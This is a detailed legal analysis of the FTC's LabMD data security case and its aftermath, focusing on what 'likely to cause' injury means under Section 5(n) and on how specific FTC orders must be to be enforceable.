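In about 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a free program popular for swapping music, on the computer of LabMD's billing manager. LimeWire let anyone on its network copy files directly from folders that other users had marked as shared. On her computer it shared the whole "My Documents" folder, which contained about 950 files, mostly music and videos. One was an insurance report from June 2007 with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 9,300 patients. It also had codes for their laboratory tests,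 including tests for HIV, herpes and prostate cancer. The report ran to 1,718 pages, so the lawyers called it the "1718 file". It stayed in the shared folder for eleven months.

In February 2008 Richard Wallace, an analyst at the data security company Tiversa, found and downloaded the file while searching for sensitive documents. Tiversa told LabMD about it in May and offered to sell LabMD its help. LabMD searched the file-sharing networks for other copies and found none. It never told the patients. Tiversa kept pressing LabMD to hire it and later claimed, falsely, that the file had spread to other users. Tiversa also gave the file to a researcher at Dartmouth, and in 2009 a Tiversa affiliate gave it to the FTC.

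Chappell found that Tiversa's chief executive, Robert Boback, had told Wallace to fabricate the evidence that the file had spread. Ramirez agreed that Boback's claims were false, and Complaint Counsel said they had not relied on those claims in their briefs. A genuine list of strangers who held the file would have been direct evidence of danger to the patients. Without one, the staff could prove only one download, by Tiversa, which wanted LabMD as a customer.

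Chappell and the commissioners both set aside another incident that at first seemed as if it might fill the gap. In 2012 police in Sacramento searched the home of two suspected thieves and found LabMD papers with the names and Social Security numbers of 600 people. The suspects later pleaded no contest to identity theft. But the complaint covered only LabMD's computer network, and nobody could show that the paper documents came from it.

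### Chappell: possible is not likely

The trial began in May 2014 and ended in July 2015, after a long delay while Wallace sought immunity from prosecution. Chappell (2015) dismissed the complaint that November in *Initial Decision*.

Chappell took his definition of "likely", "having a high probability of occurring or being true", from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. Ramirez reported that he also used "probable", which is not quite the same. A 55 percent chance of rain makes rain probable, but few people would call it a high probability. Chappell did not have to choose a figure, because he thought the staff had not shown any probability at all. He wrote that "at best" they had proved the "possibility" of harm, in a sentence the FTC quoted in its announcement.

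The staff's most direct argument was that the disclosure of medical test results had already injured the patients. Chappell answered that, even if proved, this injury would be "only subjective or emotional harm". He did not think such harm could be substantial without a tangible injury, such as a financial loss or a danger to health.

The staff also argued that thieves were likely to misuse the 1718 file. Chappell noted that only Tiversa was known to have downloaded it, that Tiversa had passed it only to the researcher and the FTC, and that no patient had complained of harm. He also found that a LimeWire user could have located the file only by searching for its exact name.

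The staff's broadest argument was that LabMD's weak security endangered all 750,000 people in its records, whether or not anyone had seen their data. Two of their experts, Rick Kam and James Van Dyke, described how identity theft harms its victims. But they assumed that LabMD's security was inadequate and did not measure the probability of a breach. JD Supra's *FTC Fails to Prove Case Against LabMD* quotes Chappell's conclusion that liability for an "unspecified and theoretical" risk of a future breach "would require unacceptable speculation".

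This was the strongest part of his decision. A survey showing that the average burglary costs a household $5,000 doesn't measure how often burglaries happen. An inspection showing that the locks are poor helps a little more, but it still doesn't give a rate, because many houses with poor locks go years without a burglary. Similarly, the staff had good evidence of LabMD's poor security and of the harm a breach could cause, but much less evidence of how likely a breach was.

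JD Supra also reported that Chappell distinguished LabMD's incidents from a hack of a store's customer database. The distinction makes sense because someone who breaks into a customer database has gone to some trouble to get the data and probably means to use it, while Tiversa wanted LabMD's file to use in a sales pitch. In the case of the hack, misuse is a reasonable prediction even before the first fraudulent charge.

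Chappell put great weight on the passage of time. LabMD removed LimeWire from the billing manager's computer in 2008, and seven years later the FTC staff had not named one injured patient. The health care lawyer Wagner (2015) thought this made the decision instructive, because Chappell had considered "the reality of the situation" and not just statistical studies.

### The Commission: disclosure is already an injury

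The blog Inside Privacy warned that LabMD's victory "may prove short-lived", since the commissioners would not have to defer to Chappell. They reversed him in 2016, by a vote of 3-0 according to the FTC. TechFreedom had argued that the commissioners had to accept his decision unless he had abused his discretion, but Ramirez called this argument meritless.

She first considered injury that had already happened. LabMD had never told the patients about the file, so nobody knew whether any of them had suffered identity theft. She therefore asked whether the disclosure of medical information is a substantial injury even if no one loses money or gets hurt, and concluded that it is.

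Her support for this was mixed. Kam had testified that disclosing even the fact that someone had a medical test can embarrass them and damage their reputation. Federal and state laws protect medical records, and courts have treated them as especially private. Ramirez also relied on the FTC's first data security case, in which the drug company Eli Lilly had revealed the email addresses of people who took Prozac. But the FTC charged Eli Lilly with deception, and the case ended in a consent order. She also pointed to tort law, which lets people sue when someone publicizes intimate details of their lives. But that rule covers details "spread before the public gaze", and the only known recipients of the 1718 file were Tiversa, one researcher and the FTC.

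The 1980 Unfairness Statement was a further difficulty. It said that emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", though it allowed for extreme cases such as debt collectors who harass people with late-night telephone calls. People who get such calls are aware of them, but LabMD's patients did not know about the file and could not have been embarrassed by it, so the injury has to be the loss of privacy itself. Most people would say that a stranger who secretly reads their diary has wronged them, even if they never find out. But whether that kind of wrong is a "substantial injury" under Section 5(n) is debatable, and Chappell's answer was closer to the ordinary rule in the 1980 Statement.

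If Ramirez was right about disclosure, LabMD had already caused substantial injury, and she needed no further finding of injury. She also found, as an independent ground, that leaving the file on LimeWire was "likely to cause" injury.

### What "likely" means

Ramirez objected that Chappell had relied on one dictionary when others define "likely" differently. She quoted Black's Law Dictionary, which defines the word in the phrase "likely to show" as "showing a strong tendency; reasonably expected". Collins defines it as "tending to or inclined" when an infinitive follows, as it does in "likely to cause".

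These definitions weaken Chappell's reading. People commonly say that smoking tends to cause lung cancer, even though most smokers never get it, so a tendency can exist where the chance is well under half. But the definitions do not fully support Ramirez's reading either. No one reasonably expects a one-in-a-thousand event, and a one-in-a-thousand chance is not a strong tendency. She accepted that the dictionaries could not settle the question and turned to the history of the statute and the earlier cases.

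She concluded from these that an injury is "likely" if there is a significant risk of it. The Commission judges significance by how probable the injury is and how serious it would be, so a practice may be unfair "if the magnitude of the potential injury is large", even when the likelihood is low. She faulted Chappell for ignoring the seriousness of the injury. A summary in the National Law Review says she faulted him for equating "likely to cause" with the probability of injury, which is slightly off because her test still includes probability.

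She cited the tractor and razor-blade cases, in which rare but severe injuries had been enough, and the Third Circuit's reference in *Wyndham* to the "probability and expected size" of harm. She also compared her test to negligence law, which Ambro had relied on in that case. None of these authorities had settled how probable a "likely" injury must be. Negligence law can help decide which risks a company should reduce, but a negligence suit usually follows an accident, so the court does not have to ask whether the accident was likely enough to justify the suit.

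LabMD wanted a threshold even higher than Chappell's, taken from the law of standing, which requires a private plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent. Ramirez rejected this in note 63 of her opinion, writing that standing limits who may bring a dispute to a court and that an executive agency enforcing a statute through its own proceedings is not a private plaintiff. She was surely right about the FTC's in-house cases, since Section 5(n) lets the agency act before anyone is hurt.

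In note 65, she chose not to treat a significant risk as a present injury. That choice had little effect on LabMD, but it matters more for a company whose data nobody has seen, because the FTC would have to show that some later event is likely.

### How far the scale slides

Ramirez's test is a sliding scale, on which a graver injury needs a lower probability. The simplest version would look only at expected harm. Suppose a 50 percent chance of a $1 million loss, which is an expected harm of $500,000, is enough to be "likely". A 5 percent chance of a $10 million loss and a one-in-2,000 chance of a $1 billion loss would then also qualify, because they have the same expected harm.

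She wrote that a low probability "may" be enough, not that any probability will do if the harm is large enough, and the word "significant" presumably excludes some risks however grave the possible harm. But she gave no minimum probability, and she added that the evaluation "does not require precise quantification". Inside Privacy had suggested that the commissioners might use the case to set a more precise standard. Instead, they replaced a strict but fairly clear standard with one that is more flexible and harder to apply.

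A scale with a minimum and a scale without one would usually lead to the same result for medical records, but they could lead to opposite results for a very large and very improbable disaster.

The probability that "likely" requires may not fall as the potential harm becomes more severe. If one in ten swimmers drowns in a river, people call the river dangerous and stay out, but they do not say that a swimmer is likely to drown. The severity of drowning affects whether the risk is worth taking, but it doesn't make drowning more probable. Section 5(n) also accounts for severity in its third part, which weighs the injury against the benefits of the practice. If expected harm alone decided the first part as well, the word "likely" would add almost nothing.

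The FTC's best answer is that Congress wanted the agency to step in early. It would be odd if the agency could act on a nine-in-ten chance of a small overcharge but had to ignore a one-in-ten chance of mass poisoning. Ramirez quoted an appeals court that had described Section 5 as having a "prophylactic purpose". This purpose is a good reason not to read "likely" as "almost certain", but a weaker reason to think the word has no lower limit, because Congress could have written "may cause" instead.

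### Judging the risk at the time

Ramirez thought Chappell was wrong to rely on what had happened since 2008. She wrote that the Commission judges the likelihood of harm "at the time the practice occurred", not by how things turned out. This must be right, because if only the outcome counted, the FTC could never act on a likely injury until it had become an actual one. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still done something dangerous. Ramirez wrote that Chappell's reasoning came "perilously close to reading the term 'likely' out of the statute", which was much the same complaint he had made about the staff.

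Outcomes can still be evidence of what the risk was. If a thousand drunk drivers got home safely, it would be reasonable to think the road was less dangerous than it seemed. How strong this evidence is depends on whether anyone would have noticed the harm. Ramirez pointed out that people rarely learn that their data was in a breach, and that even victims of identity theft usually can't tell which company the thief's information came from. Many of LabMD's patients had never heard of LabMD, because they dealt only with their doctors.

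To see how much this matters, suppose we thought, before looking at the complaints, that there was an even chance someone had misused the file.

- If a victim would have traced the theft to LabMD only 10 percent of the time, the absence of complaints lowers the chance of misuse from 50 percent to about 47 percent.
- If LabMD had warned its patients and a victim would have traced it 80 percent of the time, the same absence of complaints lowers the chance to about 17 percent.

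LabMD never warned anyone, so the lack of complaints from its patients is weak evidence that they were safe. It would also be a bad rule to let a company benefit from a lack of complaints when it had kept its customers from knowing they had anything to complain about.

Ramirez's argument has a gap, though. The FTC had received the file, including the patients' names, in 2009. Its staff could presumably have asked some of the patients whether they had suffered identity theft or received medical bills that were not theirs. A higher rate of fraud than in the general population would have been good evidence that criminals had the file, and a normal rate would have supported LabMD. Chappell was entitled to notice that the staff had not identified a victim despite having the names.

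### One chance in a million, millions of times

The staff's best evidence on probability came from Clay Shields, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. He explained how a stranger could have found the 1718 file without knowing its name. LimeWire had a "browse host" function that listed everything in another user's shared folder. Someone who searched for a popular song and found it on the billing manager's computer could have opened the list and seen the file.

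An identity thief might have found the file without searching for its exact name. The folder contained a document named "W-9 Form", and thieves look for this tax form because it lists addresses and Social Security numbers. They also search for common files that are normally kept in "My Documents", because finding one suggests that the owner has shared the whole folder by mistake. Shields's explanation fitted what Wallace had done, and Ramirez accepted it over Chappell's finding that only a search for the exact name would work.

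Shields agreed that a random user was unlikely to download the file. But LabMD's own expert had estimated that 2 to 5 million people were on the network at any one time. Shields said that with so many users, even a one-in-a-million chance would lead to many downloads over weeks or months.

The calculation is simple. If each of *n* users has a chance *p* of downloading the file, and they act independently, then:

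expected downloads = n × p

chance of at least one download = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a *p* of one in a million, 2 million users give 2 expected downloads and an 86 percent chance of at least one. With 5 million users, the figures are 5 expected downloads and a 99 percent chance. These figures cover only the people online at a single moment. Many others would have been online at other times during the eleven months, so the totals would be higher if each had the same chance.

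The arithmetic is correct, but Shields chose one in a million as an illustration, and Ramirez cited no measurement of the real figure. If the real figure was one in a hundred million, the expected number of downloads would be 0.02 to 0.05, and the chance of at least one would be 2 to 5 percent.

Independence is also doubtful, because whatever made the file easy or hard to find would have affected everyone. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that ordinary searches would never find the file, and that otherwise each user had a two-in-a-million chance of downloading it. For 2 million users, the expected number of downloads is still 2, but the chance of at least one drops from 86 percent to 49 percent.

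Wallace's download shows that someone could find the file using software that anyone could get. But he searched for exposed files for a living, so his success doesn't show how often other people would have found it.

### From a download to a theft

A download leads to identity theft only if the person who downloads the file notices what it is, wants to misuse it and manages to do so. The calculation leaves out the probability of this, which greatly affects the result. The table uses the one-in-a-million figure and gives the chance that someone misuses the file at least once.

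| Share of downloads that lead to misuse | With 2 expected downloads | With 5 expected downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 39 percent |
| 50 percent | 63 percent | 92 percent |

For misuse to be more likely than not, the share of downloads leading to misuse would have to be at least 35 percent with 2 expected downloads, or 14 percent with 5. Ramirez cited no estimate of this share. Van Dyke testified that identity thieves find this kind of data very attractive, which suggests that the share was not tiny. But most people on LimeWire wanted music, and someone who opened the file out of curiosity might have closed it again.

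The other expert evidence was about how bad the harm would be. Van Dyke noted that people cannot easily change their Social Security numbers, so a thief can use them for years. Kam explained that when someone obtains treatment under a patient's name, the two medical records can merge. The patient's record may then list the wrong blood type or omit a drug allergy, which could be fatal. This evidence is a good reason to call the potential injury large, but it does not help estimate its probability.

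Ramirez did not need proof that misuse was likely, because she had already held that disclosing medical information to an unauthorized person is a substantial injury. On her view, the injury is complete as soon as a stranger has the file. She concluded that LabMD's conduct was "highly likely to cause substantial privacy harm to thousands of consumers". If she was right about privacy, the download calculation is nearly all the FTC needs, although the one-in-a-million figure is in doubt. Otherwise, the staff had to prove that misuse was likely, and the evidence for that was thin.

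### What the Commission did not have to decide

Ramirez ultimately concluded that exposing the file created "a high likelihood of a large harm to consumers". On that finding, LabMD would have lost even under Chappell's definition of "likely". She did not need the rule that a low probability can be enough if the harm is large, so that part of her opinion is dictum. The commissioners meant it seriously, and it is their fullest account of their view, but they did not use it to find a company liable for an improbable injury.

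They also did not rule on Complaint Counsel's broadest argument, that LabMD's weak security made it liable for endangering all 750,000 people in its records, even apart from LimeWire. Ramirez wrote that the Commission "need not address" this, since the exposure of the 1718 file was enough. The commissioners vacated Chappell's decision, so his rejection of the argument does not stand as a ruling either.

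This part of the case was the most like the unlocked warehouse that no one is known to have entered. The 1718 file was different because LabMD had exposed it and someone had obtained a copy. A company with weak security and no known exposure can learn from Ramirez's opinion which test the FTC would apply, but not whether it would fail that test.

### The critics' case

TechFreedom's objection that the staff's theory made "likely to cause" redundant was weaker after note 65, because Ramirez classified the risk under those words. Critics could still argue that she had made them meaningless in another way. Any company that stores sensitive data runs some risk of a serious breach. If severity can make up for low probability and the FTC never has to quantify the risk, it is hard to see which companies would pass the first part of the test.

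Law and economics scholars Geoffrey Manne and Kristian Stout make a related criticism in *When "Reasonable" Isn't*. They argue that the FTC has taken the word "reasonable" from negligence law without the economic analysis that gives it meaning there. That analysis would compare the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces expected harm. Instead, they say, the FTC lists things a company failed to do and calls its security unreasonable, which leaves other companies guessing how much security is enough.

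Ramirez answered for the FTC that what is reasonable depends on the sensitivity and amount of the data, the size of the company, and the cost of better tools. The agency does not demand perfect security, and a breach alone does not prove a violation. Sheer and colleagues told the commissioners that the staff must offer "reasonably available evidence" of the risk but need not give an expert's figure for its probability. A reliable figure may not exist for many kinds of data theft, and a rule requiring one would give companies the most protection where the danger was least understood.

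Ramirez also had strong evidence on cost, which LabMD did not dispute. Its Windows computers already had a free setting that would have stopped the billing manager from installing programs. Free software for detecting intruders had been available since 1998. When LabMD hired a firm to test its defenses in 2010, nine tests cost $450, and the firm found urgent or critical weaknesses on four of the seven servers it examined. At least six employees had used "labmd" as their password.

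This is a good answer to Manne and Stout in LabMD's case. If a precaution is almost free, almost any expected harm justifies it, and nobody needs to know the probability accurately. It would be a poor answer if the FTC wanted a company to spend $100 million on a precaution, because the decision could then depend on whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. Even when a precaution is cheap, the FTC must separately prove that an injury is likely.

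The critics are therefore right that the FTC should have to say more about probability, but Chappell may have asked for too much. The staff could have given a range of probabilities and explained its upper and lower ends. They had Shields's testimony on how people find files, and they could have looked for evidence of how often exposed files lead to fraud.

LabMD also complained that it was a "statistical certainty" the commissioners would rule against it, whatever Chappell decided. Ramirez replied that the company had offered no evidence that they had made up their minds in advance, and that courts have long allowed the FTC to investigate, prosecute and judge the same case.

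### The order

The Commission ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive program to protect the data on its network and have an outside expert assess the program every two years. LabMD also had to notify the people whose information it had exposed and their health insurers. The order was to last twenty years.

LabMD had stopped testing samples more than two years earlier and called the order punitive. Ramirez answered that the company still had records of about 750,000 people on its computers and had not ruled out reopening. The required security program therefore covered all of those records, though the commissioners had found a likely injury only from the exposure of the 1718 file. She defended this breadth by saying that an order may go beyond the exact violation if it is reasonably related to that violation. LabMD challenged the order in the Eleventh Circuit, where the requirement that its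 program be "reasonably designed" became as important as the meaning of "likely".

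## LabMD in the Eleventh Circuit: the 2016 stay and the 2018 ruling

LabMD asked the Eleventh Circuit to set aside the FTC's order. In November 2016 the court suspended the order during the appeal, and the judges criticized the FTC's reading of "likely", though their view was only provisional. In June 2018 the court vacated the order because its terms were too vague to enforce, without deciding what "likely to cause" means. People often confuse the two rulings and wrongly conclude that LabMD won because the FTC failed to show a likely injury.

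### Why LabMD got a stay

After the FTC refused to suspend its own order, LabMD won a stay in the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), a short unsigned decision. Courts considering a stay usually ask whether the applicant is likely to win the appeal, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would hurt anyone else, and where the public interest lies. But the applicant needs to show only a "serious legal question", rather than a likely win, if the stay would just keep things as they are, harm almost nobody, and spare the applicant an irreparable injury.

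LabMD could easily show most of this from its finances. It had less than $5,000 in cash and no employees, and it owed $1 million for ending its lease early. LabMD said that obeying the order would cost more than $250,000. The FTC disputed the figure without offering its own, and the judges noted that postage for the notices alone would exceed $4,000. If LabMD paid and then won the appeal, it could not recover the money from the government.

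The judges also saw no danger to the patients during the appeal. LabMD kept its remaining records on an unplugged computer in a locked room. The judges thought it "improbable" that someone had downloaded the 1718 file years earlier, left it unused, and would misuse it before the appeal ended. They were assessing the risk from late 2016 onwards, while Ramirez had asked how dangerous the exposure was when it happened, in 2007 and 2008, so they could find harm improbable without disagreeing with her.

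### Doubts about intangible harm

In 2016 courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under the 1984 Supreme Court case *Chevron*. The judges agreed that this deference covered the FTC's reading of Section 5(n). LabMD therefore had to raise a serious doubt that the reading was reasonable, not just that it was the best one.

One doubt was whether disclosing the file could be a substantial injury when no patient had lost money or been physically harmed. Under the 1980 Unfairness Statement, emotional harm "will not ordinarily" be enough. The judges found a stricter sentence, without the word "ordinarily", in the Senate report that Ramirez had relied on. It says that emotional and other subjective harms "alone are not intended to make an injury unfair".

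The Senate report is good evidence that embarrassment alone does not count as injury. It is weaker evidence about the loss of privacy itself, which does not depend on how anyone feels. LabMD answered that this kind of harm is "purely conceptual", and the judges repeated this with apparent approval. They concluded that LabMD had made a "strong showing", but only that the FTC's findings and interpretations "may not be reasonable".

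### What range is left for "likely"

The judges then considered Ramirez's view that an injury is "likely" if there is a significant risk of it, even if its probability is low. LabMD argued that "likely" means "a high probability of occurring". The judges thought the FTC could reasonably reject that definition, because other dictionaries define it as "probable" or "reasonably expected". But they thought both of these set a higher threshold than the FTC's. They did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood", and they did not think such a reading was reasonable.

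On this view, the FTC need not prove a 90 percent chance of injury, but a 2 percent chance is too small. The judges gave no figure in between. "Probable" usually means more likely than not. "Reasonably expected" may be slightly looser. A traveler with a 40 percent chance of missing a connection might reasonably expect to miss it and book a hotel room, but one with a 5 percent chance would not. The judges' remarks therefore fit a threshold of about 50 percent, or perhaps somewhat less, but are hard to reconcile with a threshold of 10 percent.

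The judges also did not say whose injury must be likely, or over what period. If it is enough that some consumer will probably be hurt, as in *Harvester*, a company that sells a million slightly dangerous products is still likely to cause injury under their reading. Their reading does exclude a single event that will probably never happen, however many people it would hurt.

The choice of period matters most for a single event of this kind. Suppose a practice creates a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year, and the years are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is:

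- 2 percent in one year
- 18 percent in ten years
- 33 percent in twenty years, which is how long the LabMD order was to last
- 51 percent in thirty-five years

An FTC lawyer would want to count as many years as possible. But the company could reply that it will change its practices long before those years have passed, and that nearly any risk becomes likely over a long enough period.

### Problems with the judges' reading

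The judges based their main argument on dictionary definitions, and part of it is doubtful. Ramirez had stressed the Collins definition, "tending to or inclined", and the judges answered in a footnote that they did not see how this differs from "reasonably expected". The two differ because a practice can tend to cause a harm that nobody would expect in a given case.

The judges did not discuss the older cases Ramirez had cited or note 12 of the Unfairness Statement, the source of the phrase "significant risk". They also treated her sentence about low likelihood as the basis of her decision, but it was dictum, because she had found a high likelihood of harm. They did not explain why they would reject that finding. Their doubts about intangible harm may be the reason, since most of the harm she had in mind was loss of privacy.

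Still, their basic point about ordinary English is strong. Few people would call an event with a low likelihood "likely," so the FTC needs a good reason to read the word that way.

The stay decision has limited legal force. It appears in the Federal Appendix, a series for unpublished opinions, which do not bind later panels of the same court. The judges granted the stay because LabMD had "(at least) presented a serious legal question", so they did not have to answer it. Lawyers can cite the decision as the considered opinion of appellate judges on the meaning of "likely", but not as a holding.

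### The 2018 judgment

Tjoflat (2018) wrote the final judgment in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. LabMD had argued several grounds for setting the order aside, and he noted that the court addressed only one, whether the order was enforceable. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) pointed out that both sides had briefed substantial injury but the court did not address it in its holding. Tjoflat mentioned the stay in passing and did not repeat, adopt or reject what the judges who granted it had written about "likely".

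He thought the FTC could have brought a narrower case. Its complaint alleged that LimeWire was on the billing manager's computer and had exposed the patients' file. If the complaint had stopped there, he wrote, the FTC might have issued an enforceable order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. But the complaint also listed seven broad failings, such as poor training and outdated operating systems, and treated them together as one unfair practice. The order was just as broad, requiring LabMD to run a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate" to its size and the sensitivity of its data.

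### Where the standard comes from

Before turning to the order, Tjoflat wrote that consumer injury alone does not make a practice unfair, and that the practice must also violate a "clear and well-established" policy found in the Constitution, a statute, or the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. He took the quoted words from the 1980 Unfairness Statement.

The FTC had not named a source of this kind in its LabMD decision, so Tjoflat settled on the common law of negligence. Under the rule he quoted from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person is liable for invading someone's interest if the law protects that interest against unintentional invasion, the person was negligent, the negligence was a legal cause of the invasion, and the victim has done nothing that bars a claim. As he applied the rule to LabMD, the law protects patients' privacy against unintentional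 invasion, and the company's poor security had invaded it. The court then assumed for the sake of argument that the FTC was right about this and that LabMD's practice was unfair.

Because the court assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly and asked only whether the order was valid, the judgment does not determine what "likely to cause" means. The National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order Does Not Challenge FTC Authority* noted that the decision would have been "far more devastating" for the FTC if the court had addressed the meaning of that phrase. The FTC also cannot cite the judgment as agreement that a loss of privacy is a substantial injury, which the stay had raised doubts about two years earlier.

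The requirement of an established legal source could have been a serious obstacle in a case about future harm. The rule Tjoflat quoted makes a person liable for an *invasion* of an interest, which must already have happened. A company that endangers people without hurting anyone has usually not committed negligence. If the FTC always had to find its standard in existing law and negligence was the only source, it would struggle to act before an injury, even though Section 5(n) covers practices that are "likely to cause" one. To act that early, it would need a statute or another branch of the common law that prohibits creating the risk. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018) emphasized this part of the judgment soon after it came out.

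Tjoflat's public policy requirement is hard to find in Section 5(n). The provision lets the FTC consider public policy as evidence but forbids the agency to use it as a "primary basis", so it would be strange if Congress had also required it in every case. Tjoflat called this part of the provision "ambiguous" but said it does not mean the FTC may sue "purely on the basis of substantial consumer injury".

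The structure of Section 5(n) gives him some support. The FTC may not call a practice unfair *unless* it meets the three-part test, so the three parts are necessary but may not be sufficient. Similarly, a rule that nobody may drive unless they are sixteen does not give every sixteen-year-old a license. Ambro had left open in *Wyndham* whether meeting the test was enough. But if something more is necessary, the statute does not specify that it must be an established legal policy.

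### Why a court could not enforce the order

The court's holding concerned what happens when a company disobeys an order. If a company violates an FTC cease-and-desist order, the government can sue for civil penalties, which in 2018 ran up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day it continued. The maximum for a violation lasting a full year would be about $15.1 million. If the FTC has instead won an injunction from a federal judge, it can ask the judge to hold the company in contempt, but it has to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more probable than not.

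Tjoflat wrote that both kinds of order must tell the company specifically what to do or not to do, because the consequences are so severe. For cease-and-desist orders, he relied on a 1965 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, which calls for "clear and precise" prohibitions. For injunctions, a federal rule of procedure requires "reasonable detail". He thought punishing a company under an order it could not understand might deny it due process.

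He then imagined that the FTC had obtained the LabMD order from a federal judge and was trying to enforce it. The FTC complains that LabMD's program lacks a measure he called "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert testifies that it does. The order doesn't mention x, and nothing in it shows which expert is right, so the judge cannot find by clear and convincing evidence that LabMD has violated the order.

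If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the judge would be changing the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had broken it. The FTC could then return to ask for y, and later for z. Tjoflat compared this to making the FTC LabMD's chief executive and the court its operating officer. He concluded that Congress could not have envisioned such a scheme, and the court vacated the order.

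This argument is convincing for measures on which competent experts disagree, but less so for obvious failures. If LabMD had let its employees keep using "labmd" as a password, no serious expert would have defended the practice, and a judge could have found a violation without adding anything to the order. Judges and juries also decide every day whether a doctor or a driver acted reasonably, often after hearing experts on both sides. But they do so to determine liability in the first place, not to punish someone for disobeying a court.

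That difference also explains how the judgment fits with *Wyndham*, where Ambro held that the general test in Section 5(n) gave a hotel company fair notice. A statute has to cover many kinds of business, and a company that breaks it usually gets a ruling on its conduct before it faces penalties. An order applies to one company whose conduct the FTC has already investigated, so the FTC can be specific.

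A drawback of the specificity rule is that a list of measures goes out of date, and the LabMD order was to run until at least 2036. A rule against file-sharing programs would have been useful in 2008 but would do little against the attacks of 2030. A requirement of "reasonable" security covers new threats without a rewritten order. An order about the safety of an AI model would face the same trade-off, and methods in that field change even faster.

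The rule does help with arguments about probability, though, because it pushes the FTC to name the measures it wants. It is easier to estimate how much a particular measure would reduce a risk than to estimate the effect of a "reasonable" program. An expert can say, for example, that blocking employees from installing software would have prevented the LimeWire exposure.

### How the FTC rewrote its orders

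The FTC kept requiring security programs but changed how it described them. It held a hearing in December 2018 on how to improve its data security orders. According to Mondaq's *FTC Summarizes a Year of Change in Its Data Security Orders*, the commissioners announced "new requirements" in March 2019 and expected to refine them further. In early 2020 Andrew Smith, director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, summarized the results on the FTC's blog, listing seven orders from 2019, including ones against the credit bureau Equifax and the router maker D-Link. He acknowledged that the LabMD ruling was one reason for the changes.

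Each of the new orders still requires a comprehensive security program, but also specific safeguards against the problems alleged in the complaint, such as yearly staff training, encryption, limits on who can see data, and a system for installing security updates. If a company fails to encrypt data covered by the order, a judge can find a violation without hearing from two experts.

The orders are also stricter about the outside assessors who check each program. An assessor must now identify the evidence for its conclusions, including samples and employee interviews, and keep its documents for the FTC. The FTC can approve or reject the assessor every two years. Each year, the company must also present its written program to its board, and a senior officer must certify that the company has complied.

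Smith cited a study which found that companies with a security chief in top management were 35 percent less likely to have a breach. This is a correlation, and these companies may be more careful in other ways. Still, it gives a figure for how much a governance measure might reduce a risk, which the FTC had not offered for the measures in the LabMD order.

In *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (2020), Meal, Visser and colleagues rejected the agency's claim of progress. It is uncertain whether the redesigned 2019 orders satisfy the 2018 ruling, because they were settlements and the companies did not challenge them in court. The specific safeguards would probably survive a challenge, but the general duty to keep a comprehensive program is still open to Tjoflat's objection, at least where the FTC tries to enforce it without citing a listed measure.

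### *Corpay* and the requirement of a legal source

In January 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) returned to its LabMD judgment in *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay*. Corpay sells fuel cards to businesses, and the FTC had accused it of charging customers fees they had not agreed to. The company quoted the LabMD judgment and argued that the FTC had to show that its billing violated a well-established legal policy.

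The court rejected this argument for four reasons. Corpay had told the trial judge that the three-part test was the whole standard, so it could not complain that the judge had applied it. The passage in the LabMD judgment was dictum, because the court had only assumed that LabMD's practice was unfair. The passage was also "incorrect", because under Section 5(n) the FTC "may" consider public policies but does not have to. And the FTC would have met the requirement anyway, since the common law already protects customers against hidden and oppressive contract terms.

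Varona (2026) reported in *11th Circ. Backs FTC Win In False Ad Suit Against Corpay* that the Corpay decision was a published opinion, so unlike the 2016 stay it can bind later panels. Courts generally treat each independent reason for a result as part of the holding, so the court's reading of Section 5(n) is probably binding too. A company might object that this reading was dictum because Corpay's own concession was enough to defeat its argument, but the judges explained at length why they thought the LabMD passage was wrong.

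*Corpay* therefore makes cases about future harm easier for the FTC, which no longer has to find an existing law that prohibits creating a risk. Six days after the decision, Egeland (2026) cited it for the FTC's staff in *Complaint Counsel's Notice of Supplemental Authority*, filed in a case against several companies that manage prescription drug benefits. Those companies had relied on the LabMD judgment in asking the FTC to dismiss the complaint. But *Corpay* does not clarify how probable an injury must be, because the company had already charged its customers the fees.

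The case also helps show what a specific order can include. The trial judge had barred Corpay from putting fee disclosures behind a hyperlink and required it to make them unavoidable and get separate agreement to each fee. Corpay objected that this exceeded what the law requires of other companies. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the terms, partly because as few as 4 percent of the customers concerned had clicked to read the company's terms, although 96 percent had clicked to agree to them. It added that a company with a history of violations "must expect some fencing in", quoting *Colgate-Palmolive*, the decision Tjoflat had used against the FTC. So an order may require more than the law otherwise would, including positive steps, as long as the company can tell what they are.

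### "Likely to cause" after *Loper Bright*

In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Courts must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, and they follow an agency's reading only if its reasoning persuades them. It is therefore no longer enough for the FTC to show that "significant risk" is a reasonable meaning of "likely"; it has to convince a court that this is the best meaning.

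This makes the 2016 stay more useful to companies. The judges thought the FTC's reading of "likely" was probably unreasonable even when the agency was entitled to deference. A court that agreed with them about the word's meaning would have little reason to accept a low likelihood now that the FTC no longer gets deference.

But *Loper Bright* also weakens the part of the stay that favored the FTC. The judges wrote that the FTC could *reasonably reject* "high probability" as the definition of "likely", not that the definition was wrong, and a court no longer has to defer to the FTC's choice. A company could now ask a court to adopt Chappell's dictionary definition as the best reading of Section 5(n). The upper end of the range the judges left in 2016 is therefore less secure than the lower end.

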